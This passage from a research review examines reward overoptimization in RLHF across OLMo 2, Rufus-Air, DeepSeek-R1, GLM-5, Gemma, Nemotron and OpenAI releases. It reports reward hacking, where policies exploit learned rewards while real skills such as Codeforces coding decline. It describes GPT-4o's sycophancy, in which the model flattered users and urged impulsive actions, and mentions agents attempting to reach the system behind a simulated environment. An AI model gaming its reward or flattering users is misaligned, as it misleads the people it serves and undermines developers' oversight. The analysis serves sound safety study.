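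The last stage of the OLMo 2 recipe has no learned reward model, so it offers little evidence about ensembles or reward shaping. But releases like it are well suited to testing how strong the KL penalty should be and which checkpoint reinforcement learning should start from. A researcher can take the checkpoints from after fine-tuning and after DPO, train each with several KL coefficients, and compare the results on tasks the reward doesn't cover. Learning about reward overoptimization in RLHF would require repeating the comparison with a learned reward, because a penalty that is unnecessary with a reliable rule may still be needed with a reward model that the policy can exploit.

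### A learned reward placed last

The largest of these recipes to use a learned reward is Amazon's *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026). It starts from GLM-4.5-Air-Base, an open mixture-of-experts model that uses 12 billion of its 106 billion parameters for each token. After fine-tuning, the model went through six stages of reinforcement learning on reasoning, coding, instruction following and three kinds of tool use, and then RLHF.

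The team ordered the stages mainly by how easily a policy could exploit their rewards. Rewards from checkable answers came early and the learned reward came last, so that the policy would spend less time optimizing an exploitable reward. The exception was instruction following, which used a language model as judge but ran early because the researchers thought this judge left little room for exploitation. They saw no serious hacking.

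The main benefit of running RLHF last is that no later training starts from a policy that RLHF has already distorted. Wolf and colleagues found such policies hard to repair. But running RLHF last doesn't shorten it, and no later stage can correct the damage it does. Chang and colleagues did not train the same model with RLHF in another position, and they say that their order worked without claiming to have shown it is optimal.

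#### Choosing prompts that the reward model can judge

The reward came from Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, an open reward model with 8 billion parameters. The team considered prompts from three public preference datasets and first scored the chosen and rejected responses in each dataset with the reward model.

| Dataset | Usable pairs | Average score, chosen | Average score, rejected | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
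| Arena Human Preference | 53,502 | 17.06 | 12.08 | 4.98 |
| HelpSteer3 | 29,506 | 9.60 | 2.95 | 6.65 |
| HH-RLHF | 75,815 | −4.23 | −8.41 | 4.18 |

The reward model's average score gap between good and bad responses was largest on HelpSteer3, but in training on those prompts, the reward rose slowly while scientific reasoning and instruction following got worse. The researchers concluded that the reward model could not reliably score responses to such complex prompts. The score gap on existing pairs had not predicted this, much as benchmark scores did not predict results after PPO in Malik and colleagues' experiments.

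They also excluded prompts about instruction following and tool use, because the reward model could not detect whether a response met complicated constraints. Unfiltered HH-RLHF prompts noticeably harmed coding and instruction following. The final run used HH-RLHF prompts filtered to remove examples with missing, empty or otherwise degenerate responses.

Restricting the prompts keeps the policy from training directly on questions where the reward is unreliable, although what it learns from other prompts can still affect its answers to those questions. Prompt selection has the most direct support of the choices in this stage because the team based it on training experiments. But they report the results only in words, so readers can't compare the size of the damage with normal variation between runs.

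#### The length penalty and the stopping point

Responses had grown longer during the earlier stages without becoming correspondingly more useful. The RLHF stage therefore applied a linear length penalty to overlong responses, but only when their scores were positive.

That rule depends on where zero falls, which is arbitrary for a reward model trained on comparisons, so adding 5 to every score would make the length penalty apply to more responses. A team that copies this penalty with another reward model should check how many of its policy's responses score above zero. Chang and colleagues report no run without the penalty, so its contribution is unknown.

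The released checkpoint came from iteration 29. Each training batch held 768 prompts, with five responses per prompt. If an iteration is one batch, the policy had by then seen about 22,000 prompts, less than a third of the set, and written about 111,000 responses. PPO in the rebuilt summarization pipeline used nine times as many responses. Stopping this early limits how far the policy can exploit the reward, wherever this training stage comes in the recipe.

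The researchers don't explain why they chose iteration 29. During the run, they plotted the reward on the training prompts and on prompts from Arena-Hard v2, a benchmark of difficult questions and creative writing tasks. Both scores came from the Skywork model that the policy was training against, so neither could reveal that model's errors. They also tracked some benchmarks with checkable answers, which provide a better warning of overoptimization.

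#### Before and after RLHF

For the final evaluation, Claude Sonnet 4 compared the model's answers on Arena-Hard v2 with those of an older GPT-4 model. The other rows in the table are tests from the RLHF run's own evaluations, and their answers can be checked.

| Test | Before RLHF | After RLHF | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arena-Hard v2, difficult prompts | 83.06 | 89.05 | +5.99 |
| Arena-Hard v2, creative writing | 38.56 | 52.97 | +14.41 |
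| IFBench (instruction following) | 80.0 | 80.7 | +0.7 |
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 85.0 | 83.75 | −1.25 |
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 90.0 | 90.0 | 0 |

The judge came from a different developer than the reward model, which makes these gains more credible than a rise in the Skywork score. The stable results on the other tests suggest that RLHF did little damage to instruction following and mathematics. The team reports no win rate at equal length and no repeated runs, and it monitored the reward on Arena-Hard prompts during training. In creative writing, the final model still trailed the developer's post-trained version of GLM-4.5-Air, which scored 60.3.

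The comparison measures the effect of the whole RLHF stage, so it cannot show how much the reward model, the prompts, the length penalty and the stopping point each contributed.

#### A controlled comparison with a noisy judge

The clearest ablation of a reward-related choice in this recipe is from the stage that taught the model to search the web. A 32-billion-parameter language model graded each final answer from 0 to 1, and sometimes graded the same answer differently. The team compared ordinary GRPO with a version that subtracts the group's mean but doesn't divide by the standard deviation.

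Suppose one of 16 responses scores higher than the others, which all score the same. Ordinary GRPO gives that response an advantage of 3.75 whether its lead is 1.0 or 0.1, even though a lead of 0.1 may be only grading noise. Subtracting only the mean gives advantages of 0.94 and 0.09, so small differences have little influence on training.

Two runs differed only in this setting, and the one without division scored higher at every matched evaluation. Its held-out scores ranged from 55.8 to 64.8, compared with 49.7 to 58.7 for ordinary GRPO. One pair of runs can't rule out chance, but the consistent lead is encouraging.

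Yao and colleagues credited the same division for GRPO's resistance to hacking in their smallest models. The two results are compatible because their stress test gave one phrase a very large lead, which the division reduced. In the search stage, most leads were smaller than 1, and the division enlarged them. The division probably helps when the main danger is a rare, very large reward and hurts when many small differences are noise.

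The search stage also kept a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.001. The policy's entropy, a measure of the randomness of its choices, rose from 0.72 to 1.12 without the penalty and to 0.94 with it. The researchers don't give the accuracy of the run without the penalty, so this comparison is evidence only about stability.

### The choices side by side

The table lists the main mitigations in the runs that used a learned reward or a model as judge. For the mixture-of-experts policy, it gives the total number of parameters.

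| Project | Mitigation | Ablated? | Policy | Reward model | Seeds | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | KL penalty | No | 1B–6.9B | Same as policy | 4 | Two 1B runs overoptimized despite the penalty |
| Huang and colleagues | Reward whitening | Yes | 1B–6.9B | Same as policy | 4 in the main runs | Shorter summaries; similar quality at equal length |
| Ivison and colleagues | Larger reward model | Yes | 13B | 13B or 70B | Not stated | Average up 0.6 points; works with a smaller KL penalty |
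| Chang and colleagues | RLHF as the last stage | No | 106B | 8B | Not stated | Unknown separately |
| Chang and colleagues | Excluding prompts that are hard to score | Yes, without figures | 106B | 8B | Not stated | Avoided losses in other skills |
| Chang and colleagues | Linear length penalty | No | 106B | 8B | Not stated | Unknown separately |
| Chang and colleagues | No division by the standard deviation | Yes | 106B | 32B judge | One pair of runs | Higher held-out scores throughout |

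### Model size and borrowed preferences

The experiments isolate the effects of individual mitigations less well as the models grow. Those with four seeds stop at 6.9 billion parameters, and the comparison of reward model sizes uses policies of 8 and 13 billion. The 106-billion-parameter policy is about half the threshold for frontier scale by total parameters, and far below it by parameters active for each token. The only ablation with published scores at that size concerns a language model judge, not a learned reward model. Developers only partly disclose their recipes for larger models, so outsiders can't repeat the comparisons at those sizes.

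All three projects with learned rewards also relied on existing preferences. The summarization team used comparisons that OpenAI had collected on its own models' summaries, Ivison and colleagues used public datasets, and Amazon's team used a finished reward model that stayed fixed during policy training. None of them collected new preferences on the trained policy's responses, though Ivison and colleagues suggest doing so to improve PPO. Their results therefore provide no evidence about fresh preference data, which Wolf and colleagues found helpful in small models.

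Reusing a reward model may also make some precautions look more necessary than they would be for a developer with its own labelers. The Skywork model had less than a tenth as many parameters as the policy it scored, and its developers had not trained it for that policy. A larger reward model trained on the policy's own answers might score the HelpSteer3 prompts well, in which case excluding them would remove useful training data. Repeating the HelpSteer3 run with such a model would show whether the exclusion is good practice in general or only compensates for a weak reward model.

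## What frontier developers disclose about their own practice

Some developers of very large models publish parts of their post-training recipes, and these reports are the closest public evidence about mitigations at frontier scale. The developers name many more methods than they test. The reports on DeepSeek's models, Zhipu AI's GLM-5, NVIDIA's Nemotron and Google's smaller Gemma models all describe models with public weights, so they can't show how developers train closed models.

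### Adoption and evidence

A developer that uses a mitigation in a released model has judged that its benefits outweigh its drawbacks, but measuring the gain requires an ablation, a second run that leaves the method out and changes nothing else. Teams also adopt methods because they save compute, make training more stable or were already in the previous recipe.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a 671-billion-parameter reasoning model that DeepSeek trained with GRPO instead of PPO. It also reports a comparison of the two algorithms on mathematics problems, using a 16-billion-parameter model. PPO did considerably worse than GRPO at the usual default value of one setting, but nearly caught up after the researchers tuned that setting. They still preferred GRPO because it takes less tuning and doesn't need the second network that PPO trains to predict rewards. DeepSeek's adoption of GRPO therefore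 doesn't prove that GRPO produces much better policies.

During reinforcement learning, the model tended to mix languages in its reasoning, so the same team added a reward equal to the share of words in the target language. In a test on a 7-billion-parameter model, language consistency gradually deteriorated without the reward and stayed stable with it. Mathematics scores were about the same with the reward, and coding scores fell slightly. The team kept it despite the loss because people find the output easier to read.

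Adoption is also stronger evidence that a method works when the method takes a lot of compute. A team would probably drop a five-model ensemble unless the benefit was easy to see. A weight-averaged reward model takes no extra compute to run, so weight averaging could stay in a recipe for years without improving anything.

### Weight-averaged reward models in Gemma

Google's Gemma team used weight averaging in models of 1 to 27 billion parameters. The *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) describes post-training that combined distillation, in which a model learns to imitate a larger one, with reinforcement learning based on improved versions of WARM, WARP and BOND. WARM is the weight-averaged reward model that Rame and colleagues tested on summarization, WARP averages the parameters of several policies, and BOND trains the policy to imitate the result of best-of-n sampling. The averaged reward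 models learned from human feedback, while other rewards came from running code and checking answers to math problems.

The team does not explain what it improved in the three methods, so results for the published versions may not carry over. It also reports no comparison with a single reward model. Its ablations cover changes to the architecture, the vision system and the size of the model used for distillation.

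On Chatbot Arena, where human raters compare anonymous responses, the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 had a preliminary Elo rating of 1338, compared with 1220 for Gemma 2 at the same size. A lead of 118 points corresponds to an expected win rate of about 66%. But Google had also changed the architecture, the pretraining data and the rest of post-training, so the ratings don't show how much weight averaging contributed, if it contributed at all.

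Continued use in the next generation would be somewhat better evidence, since Lambert observes that many published techniques disappear from one generation to the next. The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) describes a post-training approach similar to Gemma 3's, with a new mode in which the model reasons before it answers. Its account of instruction tuning mentions neither the three methods nor any reward model, so it is unclear whether Google kept them. Even if it did, this would not be evidence at frontier scale, because the largest Gemma 4 model has 31 billion parameters, less than a sixth of the threshold.

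### A time limit on preference rewards in DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek gives the most direct account of overoptimization in a frontier-scale project. It first trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero using only rule-based rewards. A response earned reward for a correct final answer or a program that passed its tests, and for putting its reasoning in the required format. DeepSeek avoided learned reward models for reasoning tasks because it had seen policies exploit them in large-scale training, and because retraining them would take more compute and complicate the pipeline.

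These rules allowed training to run for 10,400 steps of 512 responses each, or about 5.3 million responses in total. During the run, accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

DeepSeek-R1 also had to be helpful and harmless in ordinary conversation, which no simple rule can check. The team therefore added learned preference rewards in the second of its two reinforcement learning stages, but only for the last 400 of that stage's 1,700 steps. If the batch size was the same as before, the policy generated about 205,000 responses in those 400 steps, and only some of them received a learned reward. The rule-based run for R1-Zero was 26 times as long as this 400-step period.

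#### Precautions in the reward models

*DeepSeek-R1* also describes several precautions against known biases. To label preferences for the helpfulness model, the researchers had DeepSeek-V3 compare each pair of responses four times, with the two responses in random order, and averaged the scores. They discarded pairs whose scores were close and kept the lengths of chosen and rejected responses similar across the dataset. The final dataset had 66,000 pairs.

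The helpfulness reward model had the same architecture as DeepSeek-R1, with an added layer for the score, so it was not much smaller than the model it scored. It scored only the final part of each response, not the reasoning before it. A separate safety model, trained on 106,000 prompts with responses labeled safe or unsafe, scored the whole response. Each conversational prompt was assigned to only one of the two models, so a high safety score could not offset an unhelpful answer to the same prompt.

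The team still saw reward hacking. In one run, the reward from the helpfulness model rose while performance on Codeforces, a competitive programming site, fell. They attribute this to systematic errors in the reward model and warn that more steps with preference rewards may lead to hacking, which is why they kept the final phase short.

#### How far the Codeforces curve supports the limit

One strength of the Codeforces result is that it comes from running programs against tests, which doesn't depend on a judge that could share the reward model's biases. But the helpfulness model was never meant to measure programming, so the policy might have lost some coding skill while its conversational answers really improved. Human comparisons of those answers at the same checkpoints would show whether helpfulness had also declined.

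The curve is reported without repeated runs, and neither its caption nor the accompanying text gives the policy's size. It is evidence for monitoring skills that the reward doesn't cover and stopping training when they decline. It can't show whether 400 steps is a better limit than 200 or 800, or whether an ensemble would have allowed a longer run. Amazon's team made a similar choice when it placed RLHF last and kept it short, also without comparing different lengths.

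The final benchmark scores don't isolate the effect of the preference phase either, because DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3 differ in much more than this phase. DeepSeek-R1 scored 92.3 on ArenaHard, compared with 85.5 for DeepSeek-V3. The preference labels came from a prompt in ArenaHard's format, so the reward and the benchmark may favor the same qualities, even though a different model, GPT-4 Turbo, judged the benchmark. On IFEval, where programs check whether responses follow instructions, DeepSeek-R1 scored 83.3 and DeepSeek-V3 scored 86.1. Human votes on Chatbot Arena are a more independent measure, and in January 2025 they placed DeepSeek-R1 joint first after a correction for style.

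#### The smaller pilot

To prepare for the full run, DeepSeek experimented on a model with 30 billion parameters. The researchers describe the results only as promising and say they gave them the confidence to scale up to a model whose size they round to 660 billion. Publishing the reward hacking curve at both sizes would have been more informative, since hardly anyone has measured how overoptimization changes between them.

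A full-size comparison would also have been affordable by the standards of such projects. The team estimates that training DeepSeek-R1 took 41,000 GPU-hours, or $82,000 at an assumed rental price of $2 per hour, excluding R1-Zero and the preparation of fine-tuning data. Repeating only the last 400 steps with a different limit or reward model would cost even less.

### Mixed rewards in GLM-5

*GLM-5* (2026), from Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University, describes a model with 744 billion parameters, 40 billion of them active for each token. Its reinforcement learning also starts with the rewards that are easiest to check, so the model trains first on reasoning, then on tasks that involve tools and software, and then on general conversation. The last stage was meant to reduce errors, make responses more empathetic and natural, and improve quality on particular tasks such as writing and translation.

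The general stage combines three kinds of reward. The table gives the strengths and weaknesses that the team attributes to each.

| Reward | Strength | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Rules | Precise and easy to interpret | Cover only what a rule can express |
| Outcome reward models, which score the finished response | Low variance and efficient training | More open to reward hacking |
| Generative reward models | Harder to exploit | Higher variance |

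This assessment fits DeepSeek's experience with its helpfulness model, but the GLM-5 team states it as a general observation and doesn't support it with an experiment. The team also doesn't say how it weights the three signals.

Higher variance may be the lesser problem. Averaging repeated judgments reduces noise, but not a consistent bias such as a preference for padded answers.

Mixing the signals can weaken such a bias without removing it. Suppose the reward is the average of the three scores, and padding raises the outcome model's score by 0.9 but leaves the others unchanged. The average still rises by 0.3, so the policy is still rewarded for padding. A real improvement that raises all three scores by 0.9 raises the average three times as much, so training favors it over padding if the policy can find both. That advantage shrinks if the generative model also gives longer answers higher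 scores.

The GLM-5 team adds expert human responses as anchors for style and quality because, it says, training only on model-written text tends to produce verbose and formulaic answers. But the description leaves out how the human responses enter training. They could serve as references for a judge, which would change the reward, or the policy could train on them directly, which would pull it back toward human writing much as a KL penalty pulls it toward a reference model. A team copying the method would need to know which was used.

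#### Recovering lost skills

GLM-5 has one more stage after general reinforcement learning. The final checkpoints of earlier stages become teachers, and the policy practices on prompts from each teacher's own training set. Each token the policy writes gets an advantage of

log (probability under the teacher / probability under the policy)

If the teacher gives a token a probability of 0.4 and the policy gives it 0.2, the advantage is log 2, or 0.69, so training makes the token more likely. The researchers use this to recover skills lost in later stages.

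This distillation could repair the kind of damage that DeepSeek saw on Codeforces, because a teacher from before the general stage still has its reasoning skill. It is less likely to remove bad conversational habits, because the general-stage checkpoint also serves as a teacher on the same prompts it was trained on, and it can pass on any errors it learned from the reward models. The team describes the recovery as swift but gives no before-and-after scores alongside that claim.

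### A policy that grades itself in DeepSeek-V4

DeepSeek later stopped using conventional reward models. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes models of 284 billion and 1.6 trillion parameters, both above the threshold for frontier scale. For tasks that are hard to verify, the team prepared written grading criteria and had a generative reward model apply them. The policy itself serves as the reward model, and reinforcement learning trains it both to answer and to judge.

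DeepSeek reports that this makes the scoring highly robust and requires only a small set of human annotations, but doesn't compare it with a conventional reward model where it makes these claims. DeepSeek evidently considered the change worthwhile, but needing fewer human annotations would be reason enough even if the two kinds of reward were equally easy to exploit.

Using one network as both policy and judge also carries a risk. If the network has learned something false, it may include it in an answer and then score it favorably as the judge. Training the judge can correct some of these mistakes if the human annotations cover them.

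One experiment shows why the claim of robustness needs testing. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* trained a 4-billion-parameter judge that reasons before giving its verdict, then used it to train a policy of the same size. The policy's gold rating peaked at 803 but had fallen to 501 by step 460, when a policy trained against the original, untrained judge was rated 542. Training the judge raised the peak but did not prevent the decline. For judges that gave a verdict without reasoning first, training helped throughout and raised the policy's peak from 476 to 961. These results may not apply to DeepSeek's models, which are far larger and whose judge learns along with the policy.

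The rest of DeepSeek's training recipe may do more to limit the damage from overoptimization. DeepSeek trains separate specialists for areas such as mathematics, coding and instruction following, each with its own rewards. It then trains a single model to minimize a weighted sum of KL divergences from more than ten of these specialists, computed on the single model's own responses. This step replaced the previous generation's mixed reinforcement learning stage.

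With separate specialists, a flawed reward for one area cannot directly harm the specialist in another, and the final model imitates the coding specialist on coding tasks. But if the writing reward is exploitable, the writing specialist can learn to exploit it, and the final model will imitate that behavior.

### NVIDIA's changing place for RLHF

The place of RLHF in training changes across NVIDIA's reports on its open Nemotron models. In *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), RLHF comes after reinforcement learning on many tasks at once. In *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), training also starts with verifiable rewards, then moves to software engineering, and ends with a separate RLHF stage meant to improve instruction following, robustness and the quality of interaction. In *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), verifiable rewards and RLHF run together, and the program or reward model that fits the task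 scores each response.

Each arrangement has a plausible advantage. A short separate stage limits how long the policy trains against a learned reward. In a joint stage, the policy continues to train on mathematics and coding with reliable rewards, which should counteract any loss of those skills, but it may train against the learned reward for longer. DeepSeek-R1's last stage is a compromise that uses rule-based rewards throughout and adds preference rewards only at the end.

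NVIDIA doesn't compare these arrangements in its descriptions of the stages. The order changed within one model family, which is a reason not to treat any developer's current order as established best practice. For the newer models, NVIDIA also examined its rewards before training began, a step it calls reward profiling, but it doesn't explain in its description of the stage what this involved.

Training curves would be more informative than final scores. The model family overview, *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025), includes them for the Nano model, and they show steady gains on reasoning and tool-use benchmarks. These curves cover the training on many tasks at once, so they provide no evidence about whether scores decline during RLHF.

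*Nemotron 3.5 Bolt 74B-A9B 24GB* (2026) describes a smaller model trained with RLHF against a generative reward model from Nemotron 3 Ultra. Reinforcement learning on simulated tool-use tasks then raised the model's score on 500 public tasks from 48 to 56 points. With further training, the model covered more of what each task required, but the official score stopped rising because a task counts only if coverage passes a threshold.

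For example, if the threshold were 75%, raising coverage from 40% to 60% on every task would leave the official score at zero. The extra training may have produced progress that would eventually have raised the official score, or the model may have earned easy partial credit without getting closer to finishing the tasks. The developers leave open whether a longer run would have helped. This case shows that a training score can rise without the target improving, even when the score doesn't depend on human preferences.

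NVIDIA did publish an ablation of several mitigations in its *Nemotron-Cascade* report, but with policies of at most 8 billion parameters.

### Why developers relax or drop the KL penalty

Several of these projects use a weak KL penalty or none. *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) reports five runs on a 120-billion-parameter model, all without a KL penalty. The training objective that *GLM-5* gives for tool-use tasks has no KL term either. DeepSeek-R1's training used a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.001 but replaced the reference model with the current policy every 400 steps.

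An accurate rule stays accurate however far the policy has moved. A correct answer to a mathematics problem is correct even if the reference model would almost never have written it. In Gao and colleagues' formula, β is the coefficient for losses. If a reward has so few errors that β is close to zero, quality peaks too far from the starting policy to matter, and a penalty on distance only slows learning. Rules can still be exploited, for instance when a program's tests are incomplete, but such errors do not necessarily get worse as the policy moves further.

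The penalty also discourages long reasoning. *DeepSeek-R1* explains that PPO usually subtracts a divergence penalty from the reward at every token, so longer responses lose more. At an average divergence of 0.05 nats per token and a coefficient of 0.001, a 1,000-token response loses 0.05 in reward, and a 20,000-token response loses 1.0, the full reward for a correct answer. GRPO avoids this particular length penalty by putting the divergence in the loss, separate from the reward.

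Over thousands of steps, the policy may also need to move far from where it started. DeepSeek reset the reference model to balance the freedom to move against stability. R1-Zero's run contained 26 periods of 400 steps. If the policy had fully converged in each period, then by the formula that Ackermann and colleagues used for resets, the run would be equivalent to a single one with a coefficient of 0.001/26, or about 0.00004. The policy probably did not fully converge, but the calculation shows how little the penalty restricted the total distance it could move.

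#### Other limits on movement

Other limits on the policy remain when developers drop the KL penalty. In the five Nemotron runs, researchers trained only a low-rank adapter, a small set of weights added to the frozen original ones, which restricts how much the model can change. Clipping limits individual updates, though its strictness varies widely. A token's probability can grow to 1.28 times its earlier value before clipping stops the increase in GLM-5's reasoning stage, compared with 11 times in DeepSeek-R1's first stage.

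The Nemotron runs also put some restraints in the reward. For tool use, the model normally earns the share of required criteria that it meets, minus a deduction for doing things the task prohibits. After an unrequested side effect, the reward becomes

R = 0.25c − 0.25

where c is presumably the share of criteria met. A response that meets every criterion but causes a side effect therefore scores 0. An attempt to reach the system behind the simulated environment scores −0.25, whatever else the response achieves.

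Another run penalizes responses that are longer than 32,768 tokens and score no better than their group's average. The penalty grows over the next 16,384 tokens to a maximum of 0.25. Adding a constant to every score would not change which responses are penalized, because the rule compares each response with its own group. Amazon's length penalty lacked this property because it applied only to positive scores. Both penalties are specific to their tasks, and the published settings don't include a comparison run without them.

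#### Why this says little about learned rewards

Unlike an accurate rule, a learned reward model becomes less reliable as the policy moves away from the responses used to train the reward model. A developer's success without a KL penalty on mathematics is therefore no reason to drop the penalty in RLHF. In Coste and colleagues' experiments with PPO, even conservative ensembles of reward models needed a small KL penalty to stop overoptimization.

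The KL penalty may not be the best tool for learned rewards either. Gao and colleagues found that it worked like early stopping, which DeepSeek already did by limiting the number of training steps. The last stage of DeepSeek-R1 kept most of the earlier settings, probably including the resets of the reference model. If the step count began with that stage, the team replaced the reference model at step 1,600, three quarters of the way through the preference phase. After that, the penalty no longer applied to changes the model had made in the first 300 steps of the phase. The step limit was probably the stronger restraint. None of these projects reports a frontier-scale comparison of training on the same learned reward with and without a KL penalty.

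### Practices and published ablations

The table lists the main practices and the evidence that developers give alongside them. Sizes are total parameter counts of the largest model concerned.

| Developer | Source | Practice | Size | Ablation given with the description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | *Gemma 3 Technical Report* | Weight-averaged reward models | 27B | No |
| DeepSeek | *DeepSeek-R1* | Rules instead of learned rewards for reasoning | 671B | No |
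| DeepSeek | *DeepSeek-R1* | Preference rewards only in the last 400 steps | 671B | One curve showing reward hacking, but no comparison of limits |
| DeepSeek | *DeepSeek-R1* | Reward for consistent language | 671B | Yes, on a 7B model |
| DeepSeek | *DeepSeek-V4* | Policy as its own generative reward model | 1.6T | No |
| Zhipu AI | *GLM-5* | Rules, outcome models and generative models combined | 744B | No |
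| Zhipu AI | *GLM-5* | Human-written responses as anchors | 744B | No |
| NVIDIA | *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* | Verifiable rewards and RLHF in one stage | 120B | No |
| NVIDIA | *Nemotron 3.5 Bolt 74B-A9B 24GB* | RLHF with a generative reward model from another Nemotron model | 74B | No |

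## Reward failures that reached deployed models

OpenAI has published detailed accounts of two reward errors that reached ChatGPT users. In April 2025, an update made its GPT-4o model excessively flattering. From November 2025, several newer models mentioned goblins and other creatures increasingly often. OpenAI doesn't disclose the sizes of these models, but they were among a leading developer's main products, so the accounts are rare public evidence of what safeguards miss at frontier scale.

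### The GPT-4o sycophancy update

OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o on April 25. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions. Researchers call this behavior sycophancy, the tendency to please people at the expense of honest advice.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains its updates on several reward signals at once. They cover whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they follow the Model Spec (OpenAI's published guidelines for model behavior), and whether users like them. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of responses. It also included newer data and changes to memory.

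Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. User ratings probably amplified the shift, because people sometimes favor agreeable answers.

Suppose flattery lowers the primary score by 0.3 and raises the user-rating score by 0.5. If the primary score has 90% of the weight and user ratings have 10%, flattery changes the total reward by −0.27 + 0.05 = −0.22. With weights of 60% and 40%, the change is −0.18 + 0.20 = +0.02, so training encourages flattery even though it still lowers the primary score by 0.3.

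It is unclear how new the rating signal was. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter account from a few days earlier, lists thumbs ratings among OpenAI's ordinary training signals and attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, a blog post about the longer account, Willison (2025) was surprised that OpenAI had apparently not used the ratings this way before. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation, that OpenAI's teams blamed the weight given to exchanges that users liked. If the teams were right, the ratings might have been harmless at a lower weight.

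A reward model could have predicted these ratings perfectly and still encouraged flattery, because the ratings differed from what OpenAI wanted. Several reward models trained on the same ratings would probably all have rewarded flattery, so a conservative ensemble would have helped little.

### Why the checks before launch failed

OpenAI describes several checks that could have stopped the update.

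| Check | Result | Why it failed |
|---|---|---|
| Separate tests of each change | Each change looked beneficial | The problem came from the combination |
| Offline evaluations on fixed prompts | Generally good, including on behavior | None specifically tracked sycophancy |
| Launch-blocking safety evaluations | Did not block the launch | They focused mostly on malicious users |
| A/B test with a small share of users | Users liked the new model | It lacked signals that could reveal sycophancy |
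| Hands-on testing by experts | Some testers felt the behavior was slightly off | OpenAI gave more weight to the A/B test |

OpenAI should have caught the error with an evaluation for sycophancy. Its Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy, but OpenAI had not turned that guideline into a test for new releases. Such a test was feasible, since Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that Anthropic developed one in 2022.

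The A/B test was a poor substitute because it had the same flaw as the reward. It measured ratings, preferences between responses and patterns of use, all of which can improve when a model flatters people. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred the version OpenAI later released and were more likely to return to it daily.

The expert testers had a better chance of noticing the problem because they judged the responses against the behavior OpenAI wanted. OpenAI says they did not explicitly flag sycophancy and that some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. But three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up an internal channel to discuss sycophancy. If the employees are right, the warning was more specific than OpenAI's account suggests. OpenAI launched the update anyway and later called this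 the wrong decision.

Afterward, OpenAI committed to treating problems such as deception, unreliability and poor personality as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence is qualitative and the A/B results look good. It also began adding sycophancy evaluations to its release process and planned an opt-in early testing phase for users.

### From a rollback to a new reward

Late on Sunday, April 27, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before a conversation. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version of GPT-4o, which took about a day. The rollback reversed every change in the update, so it can't show which of them caused the problem.

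The earlier version, which Hill and Valentino-DeVries identify as a release from late March, also had problems. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the last couple of updates had been too sycophantic, so the April changes probably worsened an existing problem.

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the company scored responses to realistic conversations for sycophancy and used the score as a reward in training GPT-5. On an offline evaluation where lower is better, GPT-5's fast model scored 0.052, compared with 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o. In early tests on real traffic, sycophancy was 69% less common for free users and 75% less common for paid users.

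The measurements on real traffic are the stronger evidence, because they cover what people actually asked. But OpenAI doesn't say whether the judge that measured the improvement was independent of the one that supplied the reward. GPT-5 differed from GPT-4o in many other ways, so these comparisons don't isolate the effect of the new reward. Hill and Valentino-DeVries also report that some users complained GPT-5 was colder, which a sycophancy score alone would not count as a drawback.

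Other gaps in testing took longer to close. In May 2025, OpenAI said that its research on emotional reliance was not yet part of the release process. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, which covers an October 2025 update, introduced an evaluation set for emotional reliance.

### Creature metaphors

The second error was much less harmful, but OpenAI traced its cause in more detail. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1, and use of "gremlin" rose by 52%. The words appeared in metaphors, and a single use could seem charming. OpenAI noticed the rise in November 2025 while investigating complaints about an overfamiliar tone, but did not find it especially alarming.

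A larger increase in mentions of "goblin" with GPT-5.4 led to a second investigation. Many of the mentions were in responses to users who had selected ChatGPT's Nerdy personality, whose system prompt asked for a playful and enthusiastic mentor. This personality produced only 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions. On average, a response with the Nerdy personality therefore had about 78 times as many mentions as one without it.

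The system prompt explained part of this difference. To look for a cause in training, the investigators compared outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that did not. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality scored the outputs with these words higher in 76.2% of the datasets they examined.

This is good evidence that the reward encouraged the habit, but the percentage counts datasets and doesn't measure how much extra reward the words earned. Outputs that mentioned goblins may also have been more playful in other ways. Replacing only the creature word and scoring the response again would show whether the word itself raised the reward. Stiennon and colleagues used small edits in a similar way to reveal a bias toward longer summaries.

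#### Spread beyond the personality

OpenAI applied the reward only to responses with the Nerdy prompt, but during training, creature words increased by nearly the same proportion in responses without the prompt. For example, if mentions doubled from 80 to 160 per 10,000 responses with the prompt, they might have doubled from 1 to 2 per 10,000 without it.

OpenAI attributes the wider spread to transfer from the Nerdy training and describes how reusing model outputs could reinforce it. The reward makes creature words more common, some of the resulting outputs become fine-tuning data, and the next model learns the words from them. The investigators found many such examples in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5. That model never launched with the Nerdy personality, but it used "goblin" and "gremlin" more than GPT-5.4 did.

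Auditing the personality reward before training was the safeguard most likely to catch this error early. Standard evaluations were unlikely to catch it because creature words don't make an answer wrong, and OpenAI saw no sudden drop in a score or jump in a training metric. Comparing word frequencies between releases revealed the change in November, but OpenAI did not trace it to the reward until after GPT-5.5 had begun training.

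#### What each fix changed

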